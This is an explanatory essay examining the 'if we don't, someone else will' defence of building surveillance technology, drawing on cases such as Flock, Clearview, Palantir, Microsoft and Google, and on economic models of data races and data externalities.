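# "If we don't, someone else will": why companies build surveillance technology and whether the argument for it holds

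## What the argument says and what is being built

"If we don't, someone else will" is a common defence of building surveillance technology. Companies give it when critics say a product should not exist. Officials argue that rival states will build the technology if their own country doesn't, and engineers argue that if they refuse the work, the next applicant will do it. Economists have studied the competitive pressure behind the defence, and philosophers have long disputed whether it excuses anything.

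Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that read licence plates, mostly to American police. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has promised that Flock "will not add facial recognition to our devices". But Koebler's *Surveillance Finds a Way* (2026), a newsletter of the news site 404 Media, reports that another company, VIDIZMO, has offered to take footage out of Flock's system and run face recognition on it. In May 2026 a VIDIZMO salesperson wrote to the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, that investigators could search Flock data "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". Prices started at $127 per user per month, according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's full report.

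VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, told 404 Media that the world is heading towards facial recognition, that this is "the way the world will have to be", and that Flock should offer it in a form that respects privacy. Koebler agrees that "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity", but sees this as a reason not to let surveillance companies regulate themselves. So far, VIDIZMO has done little more than make an offer. Slashdot's *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (2026), quoting 404 Media, reports Khan as saying that his company had not yet built the export tool or run face recognition on Flock footage. The Johnson City police said they never took a call.

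### Surveillance infrastructure, its builders and its customers

Surveillance infrastructure means systems that collect, store, link or analyse data about many people, whether for advertising, policing, intelligence or employers. These purposes tend to overlap, because data collected for one can serve another. Michel (2022), of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, observes that new surveillance tools are often used for purposes far beyond the original one.

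The most familiar kind of surveillance technology is ad tracking. Advertising companies, of which Google and Meta are the largest, supply code that websites and apps embed to record what people look at, and advertisers pay for the result. SecurityWeek gives a common justification that resembles "if we don't, someone else will": people will receive adverts anyway, so the adverts may as well be relevant. Many companies outside advertising now collect data too. Chris Gilliard, a privacy scholar, says in Carnegie Council's *Surveillance Tech's Infinite Loop of Harms* (2022) that every company is now "a data company that also does X", where X might be making cars or selling food.

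Data brokers gather personal data from apps, public records and other firms and sell it to customers including marketers and governments. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) buys phone location data this way, as Cushing noted in *surveillance tech* (Techdirt, July 2026). Buying is attractive partly because American police need a warrant to demand someone's precise location history, but the law is much less clear on whether they need one to buy it.

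Face search compares a photograph of a stranger with a large store of images. Clearview AI built the best-known tool using pictures from the open web. In *Clearview AI has reached 'turning point' with US legal challenges* (Swift, 2024), the company's founder describes its US law enforcement customers. ICE also pays for the tool. According to the New Statesman, Google, Amazon and Facebook had withheld similar tools because they considered them too dangerous.

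Licence-plate cameras photograph passing cars and log the plate, make, model and colour. Flock has more than 100,000 of them in the US (Constantin, 2026, *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*). Its earliest customers were homeowners' associations, which still made up more than 40% of the business after four years (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). Police contracts then came to dominate, and Flock's annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. Some police departments pay with grant money, which vendors help them get. *Selling Safety* (2026), from the digital privacy group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites grant-assistance pages for equipment from Flock, Motorola, Axon and FLIR.

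The cameras are useful to both good and bad users. After the December 2025 shooting at Brown University, police in Providence searched 30 days of history from more than 70 Flock cameras, identified the suspect's rental car and traced him within a week. In August 2026 a Florida officer faced arrest after making, by Gioino's account, more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car.

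Phone spyware secretly takes over a phone and copies its contents. Private firms such as NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru build it and sell it to governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, counted 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. A vendor's ownership is often hard to trace. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, traced NSO Group through at least five layers of holding companies. SMEX also saw no indication that governments were using spyware less often.

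The newest kind of surveillance technology is AI that analyses bulk data, including data that other systems collected years earlier. Flock's cameras now come with a text search, and 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police have used it at least hundreds of times to look for people, with queries such as "person on skateboard". Flock has also planned a product that would join licence plate reader (LPR) records to data from brokers and data breaches, letting police "jump from LPR to person", according to leaked audio in 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*. Palantir, whose customers include armed forces and government agencies, sells software that links records across databases. The developers of general AI models also sell to governments, and in 2026 the use of those models for mass surveillance led to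 a public dispute with the Pentagon.

### Four claims in one sentence

People who say "if we don't, someone else will" usually mean several things at once:

- The prediction: somebody will build this system.
- The counterfactual claim: our holding back would change little.
- The comparative claim: it is better that we build it than that they do.
- The moral claim: so we may build it.

Each can be true while the next is false.

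David Scalzo, an investor in Clearview, relied almost entirely on the prediction that the technology will be built anyway. "You can't ban technology", he told the reporter Kashmir Hill, while allowing that the result might be "a dystopian future or something". Magzter's *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible*, which quotes him, calls this belief in inevitability a founding principle of Silicon Valley and rejects it. But many of the industry's opponents make the same prediction. In These Times' *How Israeli Spyware Endangers Activists Across the Globe*, a hostile account of NSO Group, predicts that many rivals would replace the company if it collapsed, and that states would take over if every private firm shut down. Gilliard, however, counts "someone is going to build it" among the most harmful ideas of recent decades, because people who accept it stop asking whether a thing should exist.

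Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't settle when the system arrives, how many people it covers, how well it works or what it costs. The counterfactual claim is about these things. An actor's counterfactual difference is the gap between what happens if the actor goes ahead and what would have happened without that actor. If VIDIZMO finishes its tool, a police department that wants face search on Flock footage will have to export the clips, load them into a second system and pay a second vendor. If Flock had built the feature, it could have offered it directly to customers in more than 5,000 communities. Face search on Flock footage exists in both cases, as predicted, but Flock's refusal would still have made a considerable difference.

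If holding back would change little because several vendors sell nearly the same thing, the comparative claim is hard to defend, since a firm whose product is interchangeable with its rivals' is not obviously a better supplier. In NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026), privacy experts say that cities that leave Flock's plate cameras for a competitor's get something no better. But if a firm's version would be much safer than its rivals', its holding back would make things a good deal worse. Speakers often overlook this tension. A firm can consistently make both claims only by saying that the system will exist either way and that the builder affects its safeguards.

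One can check whether a given builder's safeguards are better, and a firm's general reputation is a poor guide. In August 2026 Flock recommended that customers delete data after seven days, but Gioino reports that one of its agreements with the Los Angeles police has the company keeping data for five years. Langley says Flock would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law. Dozens of officers have lost their jobs or faced arrest for misusing the database, but Flock has not yet dropped a customer over abuse of its cameras.

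Finally, building surveillance technology can be wrong even if the firm does less harm than another builder would. If it is wrong to record the movements of everyone in a town, a firm that keeps the records only briefly and has good audit logs may still be doing wrong, though it does less harm than a careless one. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that difference justifies the work, often using Bernard Williams's example of a chemist offered a job in weapons research.

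Many defences of surveillance do not rely on the claim that someone else would build it. Langley says that Flock solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, writes that the company was created "to protect the realm" and that hundreds of service members have thanked him for it. If these defences succeed, they justify the work even if nobody else would do it. The replacement excuse is narrower. A person who uses it tries to justify an act they would otherwise think wrong by appealing to their replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing in their place.

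### A state, a firm and an engineer

How replaceable a speaker is depends on who is speaking, and the evidence differs too.

When officials say that a hostile power will build the system anyway, they are worried about falling behind in a capability. The hostile power's system would usually not be a substitute for their own. If the United States declined to track its own residents, a Chinese system for tracking Chinese residents would not fill the gap. The evidence for the worry is what is known about foreign programmes, much of it secret. States are also the main customers for several of these tools, so a state that holds back removes some of the demand, while a firm that holds back does not.

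For a firm, the evidence is commercial and fairly easy to find, because one can look at who sells a similar product and what customers do after they cancel. Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada have sold license plate readers for years, and NPR reports that some of the cities leaving Flock are switching to competitors. The Carnegie Endowment found the same pattern in spyware, where governments moved from older suppliers such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru. Investors, however, look for firms that are hard to replace. When the venture capital firm a16z led a funding round for Flock in 2021, its partners called the company "effectively the only game in town". A firm that makes this claim to investors will find it hard to argue to critics that others could do the same work.

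An engineer's replaceability depends on whether the employer can fill the post, how quickly, and with someone equally able. It can differ from the firm's replaceability in either direction. A rare specialist, for example, may be hard to replace at a firm with ten competitors. Engineers can also tell themselves that the consequences are someone else's responsibility. Hill, who interviewed many of the researchers who developed face recognition over several decades, told an audience at the University of Virginia's law school that everyone in the chain had assumed someone else in it would deal with the social implications.

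### Why each firm builds

The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, is a simple model of the pressure on firms. In it, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both go ahead. Suppose two firms, A and B, could each add face search to their cameras. The numbers below show how well each firm does overall, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
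|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If neither firm builds the new feature, they share the market, avoid the feature's cost and the public anger it brings, and each get 3. If only one builds it, that firm wins customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both build it, neither gains an advantage, both face the cost and the anger, and each gets 2.

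If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A therefore gains a point by building, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

In the model, firms that would all prefer a world without the product can still end up making it, which gives the prediction some support. B builds whether or not A does, so one firm's restraint may not stop the other. But the table includes no payoff for the people the cameras record, so the model cannot settle whether building is right. The result also depends on the payoffs chosen. If a law, a boycott or the firm's own scruples cut the lone builder's payoff from 4 to below 3, a firm that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

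### Where the main views part

There are four main views of the argument. Some people think competition forces firms to collect data, so a single firm has little real choice. Others think a responsible firm should build the technology first so that a safer version spreads. Opponents of both views say law or agreement can stop the race. And some hold that even if the race cannot be stopped, a firm is not excused for building the technology just because someone else would have built it.

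Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how much a firm gains from more personal data, and about whether a rival steps in when one firm holds back, how soon, and with a product as capable. They also disagree about whether a careful builder's safeguards last once a large customer wants them removed, and whether rules can change incentives enough that a firm can hold back without losing. Market studies can't settle the moral questions, which are whether a person is responsible for a harm that would have happened without them, and whether doing a bad thing more carefully than the next firm would is a good enough reason to do it.

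## The view that competition forces firms to collect data

A firm that collects less personal data than its rivals may end up with a worse product, less advertising revenue and less interest from investors. People who think competition forces firms to collect data argue that a firm that stops on its own loses business to those that continue, while the public gains little privacy. This could be true even if nobody in the industry likes surveillance. On this view, only a rule that binds every rival can help, because only then can a firm collect less data without losing business to the others.

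The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a trap works once the payoffs are given, and economists have tried to explain why firms would face those payoffs. *Emerging Markets for RFID Traces*, an early paper by Bauer, Fabian and colleagues on radio tags in consumer goods, assumes that a firm's data is worth less to it the more data its rivals have. In the paper's model, a firm's payoff is the value of its own data divided by the average value of its rivals' data, minus what its own data costs.

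Suppose firms A and B each hold 10 units of data, worth 1 per unit and costing 0.02 per unit. A firm's payoff is the value of its data divided by the value of its rival's, minus the cost of its own data, so each gets 10/10 − 0.2 = 0.8. If A doubles its data to 20 units, its payoff rises to 20/10 − 0.4 = 1.6, while B's falls to 10/20 − 0.2 = 0.3. B can get back to 0.6 by doubling its data too. Both firms then hold twice as much data but are worse off than when they started. Bauer and colleagues admit that the formula is crude, but the race depends only on a firm gaining from its own data and losing from its rivals'.

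### Products that improve with use

Rivals' data can hurt a firm by making the rivals' products better. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, use the term "data-enabled learning" for the way products improve through the data their users produce. These improvements can attract more users, who produce more data. Google Maps learns across users, so each driver's movements improve the traffic predictions that all drivers see. Google's Nest thermostat learns about one household, so the longer a family uses it, the more the family would lose by switching to another brand.

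In the model, two firms compete repeatedly on price for the same customers. A product's value to a customer is its value without any data plus a bonus that grows with the number of past customers, up to a limit. Once both firms have reached their limits, the firm whose product has the higher total value wins the market.

Suppose two map apps would each be worth 10 to customers without data. One uses drivers' full location histories, which adds 5 to its value. The other deletes the histories after a day and gains only 3. The first app is then worth 15 and the second 13, so the first can charge almost 2 more and still win every customer. Real customers have different tastes, so the second firm would probably lose only some of them, but competition would still push it to keep more data.

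Firms compete fiercely for customers early on, and may sell below cost, because each customer's data improves the product later. In the basic model, if one customer's data also improves the product for others, a firm that wins one period wins all the later ones.

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a harsher result. In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and a firm with more data about its users can improve quality more cheaply. More users today mean better quality tomorrow, which attracts more users. From almost any initial difference in quality, the market tips, meaning that one firm ends up with nearly all of it and the other never recovers more than a negligible share. The weaker firm stops investing because the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader then has little reason to invest either. Hiring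 the leader's engineers would not help the weaker firm much, since the leader would still have the data.

Tipping can also spread to other markets. If data from one market is useful in a second, a firm that dominates the first can enter the second with an advantage over established firms. Prüfer and Schottmüller use this to explain why Google's parent company, Alphabet, moved from search into areas such as cars, health care and finance. A carmaker that has never competed on data may then feel it has to start doing so.

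The two models differ on whether a firm eventually stops learning from more data. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model it does, so an entrant with less data can overtake the leader if the entrant can eventually get more value from data. Prüfer and Schottmüller put no upper limit on quality, so the advantage of a head start never disappears. The right assumption depends on the product, and choosing it requires measuring how quickly extra data stops helping. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for managers, Hagiu and Wright write that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

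That scepticism weakens the case for collecting data, but it does less to reduce the pressure on firms to collect it. Hagiu and Wright attribute the belief they criticise to many executives and investors. A founder whose investors hold that belief may have to collect data to raise money, even if the data never improves the product.

Learning from data also justifies less collection than firms sometimes suggest. A mapping service needs data showing that traffic on a road has slowed, but it may not need to keep a named driver's movements for years. Prüfer and Schottmüller consider making rivals share anonymised user data, which makes sense only if the data stays useful without names. Hagiu and Wright find that the right firm wins in their basic model, but that model counts what customers get from the product and what it costs to make, and leaves out any loss of privacy.

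### Why personal data is so cheap

Data-enabled learning explains why firms want data, but not why people hand it over for so little even though many say they value their privacy. Part of the reason may be that one person's data reveals a good deal about other people, an effect economists call a data externality.

Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbors with similar jobs, habits and tastes. Each values their privacy at 10, and an advertising platform would earn 7 from knowing everything about each of them. If neither person's data revealed anything about the other, the platform wouldn't buy any, because it would have to pay each of them 10 for data worth 7.

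But Ann and Ben are so alike that either one's data reveals 80% of what the platform wants to know about the other. Once Ann has sold, Ben has lost 8 of his 10 even if he doesn't sell. Refusing would protect only the remaining 2, so he will sell for 2. Ann is in the same position if Ben sells. If each expects the other to sell, the platform can buy from both for a total of 4 and earn 14.

They might both refuse, since neither would accept 2 if the other were sure to refuse. The platform can avoid this by paying Ann her full 10. It then earns 7 from what it learns about her and another 5.6 from what it learns about Ben, who gets nothing.

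| | Platform | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sell for 2 | +10 | −8 | −8 | −6 |
| Only Ann sells, for 10 | +2.6 | 0 | −8 | −5.4 |

The platform profits from either kind of sale, although each destroys more value than it creates. Ben values his privacy at 10, but his price is only 2 because most of that privacy is gone before anyone asks him. His low price therefore doesn't show that he hardly cares about privacy.

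Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, work this out for any number of people and many patterns of resemblance. With two people, the price of each person's data falls by two thirds as the correlation between their data rises from zero to nearly one. At that point the platform still buys from both, even if they value their privacy at almost four times what the information is worth to the platform. In larger groups, much of the harm comes from people who care little about privacy and resemble people who care a lot. If the people who cared most resembled nobody else, a single platform would collect the right amount of data.

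In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan study a company that buys data from consumers and resells it to a producer, which can use it to set prices. The company has to pay each person only for the additional harm their data causes, given what other people's data already reveals. As more people sign up, each person's data adds less harm, so the payment per person shrinks, and the total may shrink too. In practice, most platforms compensate people with free services rather than money.

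Bergemann and colleagues find that markets can also collect too little data. Sometimes pooling data would help consumers work out what they want, but nobody can profit from doing it. They also find that when consumers are alike at the outset, the company profits most by removing names whenever passing them on would reduce the total gains from trade. So the most intrusive version of a product is not always the most profitable.

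Acemoglu and colleagues show that competition between platforms need not raise the price of data to reflect what privacy is worth, and can make things worse. If everyone uses one platform that declines to buy data from people whose data would expose others who care a lot about privacy, then under some conditions a rival can lure away some of the people the first platform turned down and pay them for their data. The original arrangement then doesn't last. It can last if people gain enough from being on the same platform as everyone else to stay there. Where it can't, the theory comes close to proving the claim that "if we don't, someone else will".

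### Customers who cannot see what a firm collects

A firm that collects less data could still do well if customers rewarded it for that, but customers often don't know which firms collect less.

The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose good cars are worth $10,000, bad ones ("lemons") are worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. If half the cars are good, buyers will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the share of lemons rises, buyers lower their offers, and in the end mostly lemons are for sale.

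Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet*, applies the idea to online tracking. A website that doesn't track its visitors gives up the income from tracking. It could make up the loss if visitors preferred it for that reason, but it gains little or nothing this way because visitors can't see where their data goes after the page loads, and a site that tracks everyone can also say that it cares about privacy.

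The studies he cites suggest that visitors knew very little. In one American survey, only 40% of respondents thought that email providers scanned messages to target adverts, and 29% thought it would never happen. Another study followed the clicks of almost 50,000 households and found that people opened software licence agreements between 0.1% and 1% of the time, usually too briefly to read them. Reading the privacy policy of every site you visit would take several weeks a year. This evidence is old, and people have heard far more about tracking since. But knowing that tracking is common does not help a customer tell which of two firms tracks less.

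If ignorance is the problem, publishing what firms do should help. Maass, Walter and colleagues (2018) tried this in *On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency* with 152 German health insurers, whose website visitors may reveal illnesses by what they look up. They scanned each site for trackers and security flaws, published a ranking, and asked the insurers for comment. Only 27% replied, some with legal threats. Only 12% of the sites improved over the following months, and most of those belonged to insurers that had not replied.

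Some answers fit the view that competition drives tracking. One insurer wrote that it needed tracking to judge its online marketing and to provide the personalised content that users increasingly expected. Another respondent was surprised to learn that less intrusive tools existed, which looks more like inattention than pressure from rivals. At the start, 39 of the 152 sites had no third-party trackers, so an insurer could evidently do without them. The experiment was also a weak test of whether customers reward privacy, since publishing a ranking probably puts little pressure on insurers if their customers don't have time to look at it.

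### Advertisers, investors and governments

Many firms that collect personal data earn their money from someone other than the people they collect it from. An advertising platform may therefore have to satisfy advertisers, who want precise targeting, even when its users would prefer less tracking.

In December 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine social media and video streaming companies to explain how they collected and used data, according to the law firm Hunton. *FTC Report on Streaming and Social Media Companies* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, names Amazon, Meta, YouTube, X, Snap, ByteDance, Discord and Reddit among them. In September 2024, FTC staff published their findings as *A Look Behind the Screens*, which described "vast surveillance" aimed at making money from personal information, including information about people who did not use the services.

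The staff saw an "inherent tension" between protecting privacy and running a business that depends on users' data. Piracy Monitor's *US FTC* quotes their warning that many companies might keep up "a pretense of privacy-focused practices" until a law required them to do better. Mintz (2024), another law firm, notes that the staff judged self-regulation to be failing and asked Congress for comprehensive privacy legislation.

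The report is good evidence that these companies profited from collecting data and did not restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that rivals made them do it. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, counted the nine among the largest and most powerful companies running such platforms (*Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). A powerful company may collect a lot because its users have nowhere else to go. Maass and colleagues cite Kerber, who thinks a lack of competition may be partly why online companies offer so little privacy. The two explanations are compatible if markets tip toward one firm. Firms may compete for data while the market is open, and the winner may keep collecting afterwards because nobody can punish it for doing so.

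Governments add to the demand for data when they buy it from brokers, and Bauer and colleagues expected them to find this more convenient than building their own sensors. A firm that gathers data for advertising may then be able to sell it a second time, while a rival that doesn't collect the data gives up both sources of revenue.

The same pressures now apply to conversations with AI assistants. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and developers can use the conversations to improve their models or choose adverts. OpenAI already trained on its consumer users' chats unless they opted out. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained on consumer chats by default, announced that it would do so unless users opted out. It would also keep the chats of users who did not opt out for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic said the data would make its models safer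 and more capable. In October 2025 Meta announced that from that December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the adverts and posts they saw.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that adverts would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of adverts. So Anthropic moved towards its rivals on training data but not on advertising. This is roughly what one would expect if the way competition constrains a firm depends on how the firm makes its money, because a developer that earns its income from subscriptions and business customers can do without adverts more easily than without a better model. But none of these announcements shows that a rival's conduct caused the change.

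### Microsoft's call for a floor

Microsoft made one of the clearest public statements of this view, about face recognition. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called for "thoughtful government regulation" of the technology (Vanian, 2018, *Microsoft President*). In December he went further, warning in a company blog post, *Facial recognition*, of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which tech companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. He proposed a legal "floor of responsibility" for the whole market.

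Smith gave a speech on the subject the same day, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018). He said Microsoft had turned down deals because it feared customers would use the technology in ways that put people's rights at risk. He worried that while some companies acted responsibly, others that thought less about the issues would "cause the market to tip". He wanted legislation in 2019 because he thought the technology would be far harder to control once it had spread.

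Microsoft's proposed law had several parts:

- Suppliers would have to document what their systems could and could not do, and let independent testers check them for accuracy and bias.
- Trained people would have to review results before anyone used them for decisions with serious consequences for a person.
- Businesses would have to post a clear notice wherever they used face recognition to identify customers.
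- Police could use it to follow a specified person through public places only with a court order or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury.

Smith started from the same prediction as a vendor who says "if we don't, someone else will", but he used it to argue for a law rather than to justify taking the deals. If a firm believes its restraint is futile because its rivals won't hold back, a law that also restrains the rivals directly addresses that complaint.

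Microsoft's own position in 2018 suggests that the competitive pressure was not yet irresistible. The company had turned business away, yet its algorithms ranked at or near the top in US government tests. It also sold so many other products that it could afford to lose a few contracts. A start-up that sells only face recognition would find it much harder to turn customers away, and Smith's argument is strongest for such firms.

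Microsoft's proposed law was also fairly weak in places. It would have treated shoppers as consenting to face recognition if they walked past a clear notice and entered the shop. Someone with only one supermarket nearby would have had little choice. Microsoft acknowledged that consumer groups would want more and that European law already went further. It was also helping shops use the technology, so its proposal would have allowed that part of its business to continue.

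### Firms that sell privacy and firms that ask for rules

Some firms make a selling point of collecting less data, which seems to contradict the claim that competition rules this out. Apple advertises its privacy protections, and the search engines DuckDuckGo and Startpage promise not to collect user data. In the example of the two map apps, the careful app was worth 13 and its rival 15. If customers valued the deletion of their location history at 3, the careful app would be worth 16 and they would choose it.

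Competition does not force every firm to collect as much data as it can. A firm that collects less is at a disadvantage when customers don't value its restraint or can't verify it, or when it has no other income to make up for the lost revenue. Apple makes most of its money from selling devices, so it can limit its data collection more easily than a company that lives on targeted adverts. DuckDuckGo makes a privacy promise simple enough for customers to understand. These firms show that companies can offer privacy and still compete, though Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2015 that virtually every popular website let third parties track its visitors.

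Data externalities limit what even an honest privacy firm can sell. Ben can buy a private phone and use a private search engine, but if Ann sells her data he still loses 8 of his 10. His purchases can protect only the last 2, because the rest depends on what Ann and people like her do. This is perhaps the best reason to think that consumer choice can't replace a common rule.

Large firms may also ask for rules because the rules will hurt their smaller competitors. A big company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over millions of customers, which a start-up cannot do. According to JD Supra's *FTC Report highlights agency’s competition concerns related to data collection and usage*, FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak warned in her partial dissent from the 2024 report that new privacy requirements would create significant barriers to entry. A limit on future collection could also protect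 an incumbent that already holds a lot of data. Smith expected the opposite suspicion, that Microsoft wanted regulation because it had fallen behind. He replied that it favoured a law "because we are ahead", which does not address the concern about smaller competitors.

Making leading firms share their data might help entrants. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that sharing would stop the market from tipping, though it could raise or lower overall welfare. But Hagiu and Wright (2021) point out that firms that expect to share their data have less reason to attract customers with low prices, and they warn that both mandatory sharing and privacy restrictions may hurt customers. Sharing also gives more firms access to personal data, unless anonymisation works well. Mandatory sharing may therefore make competition fairer for firms while doing little for the people whose data they collect.

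An incumbent's argument can be both self-serving and true, but its lobbying can show whether competition really forces it to collect data. A firm caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a reasonable rule that binds all its rivals. The online marketing industry had a chance to support such a rule when early drafts of the European Union's 2002 e-Privacy Directive would have made firms ask for consent before placing certain tracking cookies. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the industry lobbied fiercely against this, and that the final text contained only a vague "right to refuse". The EU did not require consent until 2009. Some firms may have had fair objections to the drafting, but firms that fight a common limit on tracking can't blame their tracking on competition alone.

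## The view that a responsible firm should build it first

Brad Smith expected careless firms to sell face recognition if careful ones held back, and he asked for a law. Other technology executives make the same prediction but conclude that a careful firm should build the technology itself. They say that if it is coming anyway, what matters is who builds it, with what safeguards and for which governments. This argument, the comparative claim, can make building the technology look like a duty.

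### Palantir's case

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, make this case in their book *The Technological Republic* (2025). They complain that American software companies have devoted their talent to advertising, shopping and social media. They argue that engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the country and preserve the lead that the United States and its allies hold over their adversaries. They add that the protection of individual rights against the state developed in its modern form in the West, which would give people who care about privacy a reason to care who leads. They reply that "purity comes at a cost" to those who would rather keep business and government apart.

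In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book. The fifth point is that AI weapons will be built regardless, so the question is "who will build them and for what purpose". The point concerns weapons, not surveillance, but Karp has reasoned the same way about military AI in general. In a television interview quoted by the technology site Input, he said the country with "the most powerful AI will determine the rules".

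In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Karp told Mathews (2026) that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would hold back. His problem is therefore a lack of trust, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player builds even when the other side holds back. Because he is sure the adversaries will build, he wants the Pentagon to have "wide license" to use AI. He is "totally in favor" of limits for agencies that work inside the United States, and would like the industry to impose them on itself.

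Palantir's defence of its domestic work relies more on safeguards. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) about its work for ICE, Palantir (2026) argued that protecting human rights "requires engagement" with institutions whose work is in tension with some of those rights. The company wrote that it treats the law as a minimum and regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values.

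Its main technical safeguards are permissions and audit logs. Permissions control which records each user can open, so an agency could let a smuggling investigator see travel records but not medical ones. Audit logs keep a lasting record of what each user does, which can help a supervisor catch an officer who looks up his estranged wife. Karp told shareholders in February 2026 that investing in a platform with such controls was the "single most effective means" of guarding against intrusions into private life, according to Reuters' *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales* (2026). Palantir sells such a platform and reported the same day that its quarterly revenue from the US government had risen 66% in a year, to $570 million.

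### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google did not say which norms it meant, and Fortune (2018) called the pledge vague. The company said it would still work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

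Google also promised to consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available". So replaceability was already part of its policy, since Google would presumably worry less about a tool that customers could get elsewhere than about one that only Google could supply.

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. In *Responsible AI*, the company described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. Google now had three broad tenets, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher at the time, recalls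 in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that Hassabis later said "nothing's changed about our principles".

The hope that democracies will lead in AI is a reason for Google to build capable AI. It is a weaker reason to drop a ban on surveillance that breaks international norms, because a democracy can lead without that kind of surveillance. Google could argue that its general commitment to human rights already covers the uses on its list of banned applications, or that the common standards published since 2018 had made the list unnecessary. But a general commitment is easier to reinterpret than a list when a customer asks for something specific.

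### A reluctant supplier

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a less enthusiastic case in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post about his company's agreement to supply AI for classified military work. He would prefer AI companies to work on science, health care and education before anything related to weapons or spying. "If someone has to do it", he would rather it were not his own company.

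Barak is very worried about AI surveillance. Authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies to watch their citizens, and in East Germany 1% of the population served as informants. AI agents could do much of this work without leaking or disobeying. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each agent might behave properly but lack the information to detect that its superiors had picked the target for political reasons.

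He nevertheless sees the agreement as a chance to set safeguards. He wants AI companies to measure and track the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the safeguards need not be perfect, because surveillance has to work on a mass scale to be mass surveillance. He is glad that OpenAI will not, for now, work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. But he writes that the "true test" will be the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI builds, not the language of the contract.

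Barak disagrees with Karp about the foreign threat. He thinks Americans don't need to give up their privacy to be safe, because the United States has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a military budget larger than China's and Russia's combined. So a person can want a careful supplier without believing that a race with China makes the work necessary.

### What has to be true

The comparative claim justifies building only if several things are true:

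- A worse supplier is ready to do the work.
- The firm's safeguards hold when a customer wants them removed.
- The firm's entry does not speed up its rivals or enlarge the market.
- The firm can leave if things go badly.

Suppose a careless rival's system would do 100 units of harm and a careful firm's would do 60, and that both would be equally useful. If the rival is certain to build, the careful firm prevents 40 units of harm by taking its place. But if there is only a 50% chance that the rival will build, holding back leads to 50 units of harm on average, less than the 60 from building. Building does less harm than holding back only if the chance that the rival will build is above 60%.

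The required chance rises if the safeguards might fail and leave the firm's system as harmful as the rival's, or if the firm's entry leads to more surveillance overall.

| If the firm builds | Average harm | Building does less harm if the chance of a rival is |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 60 | above 60% |
| Safeguards have a 50% chance of failing | 80 | above 80% |
| Safeguards hold, but total use grows by half | 90 | above 90% |
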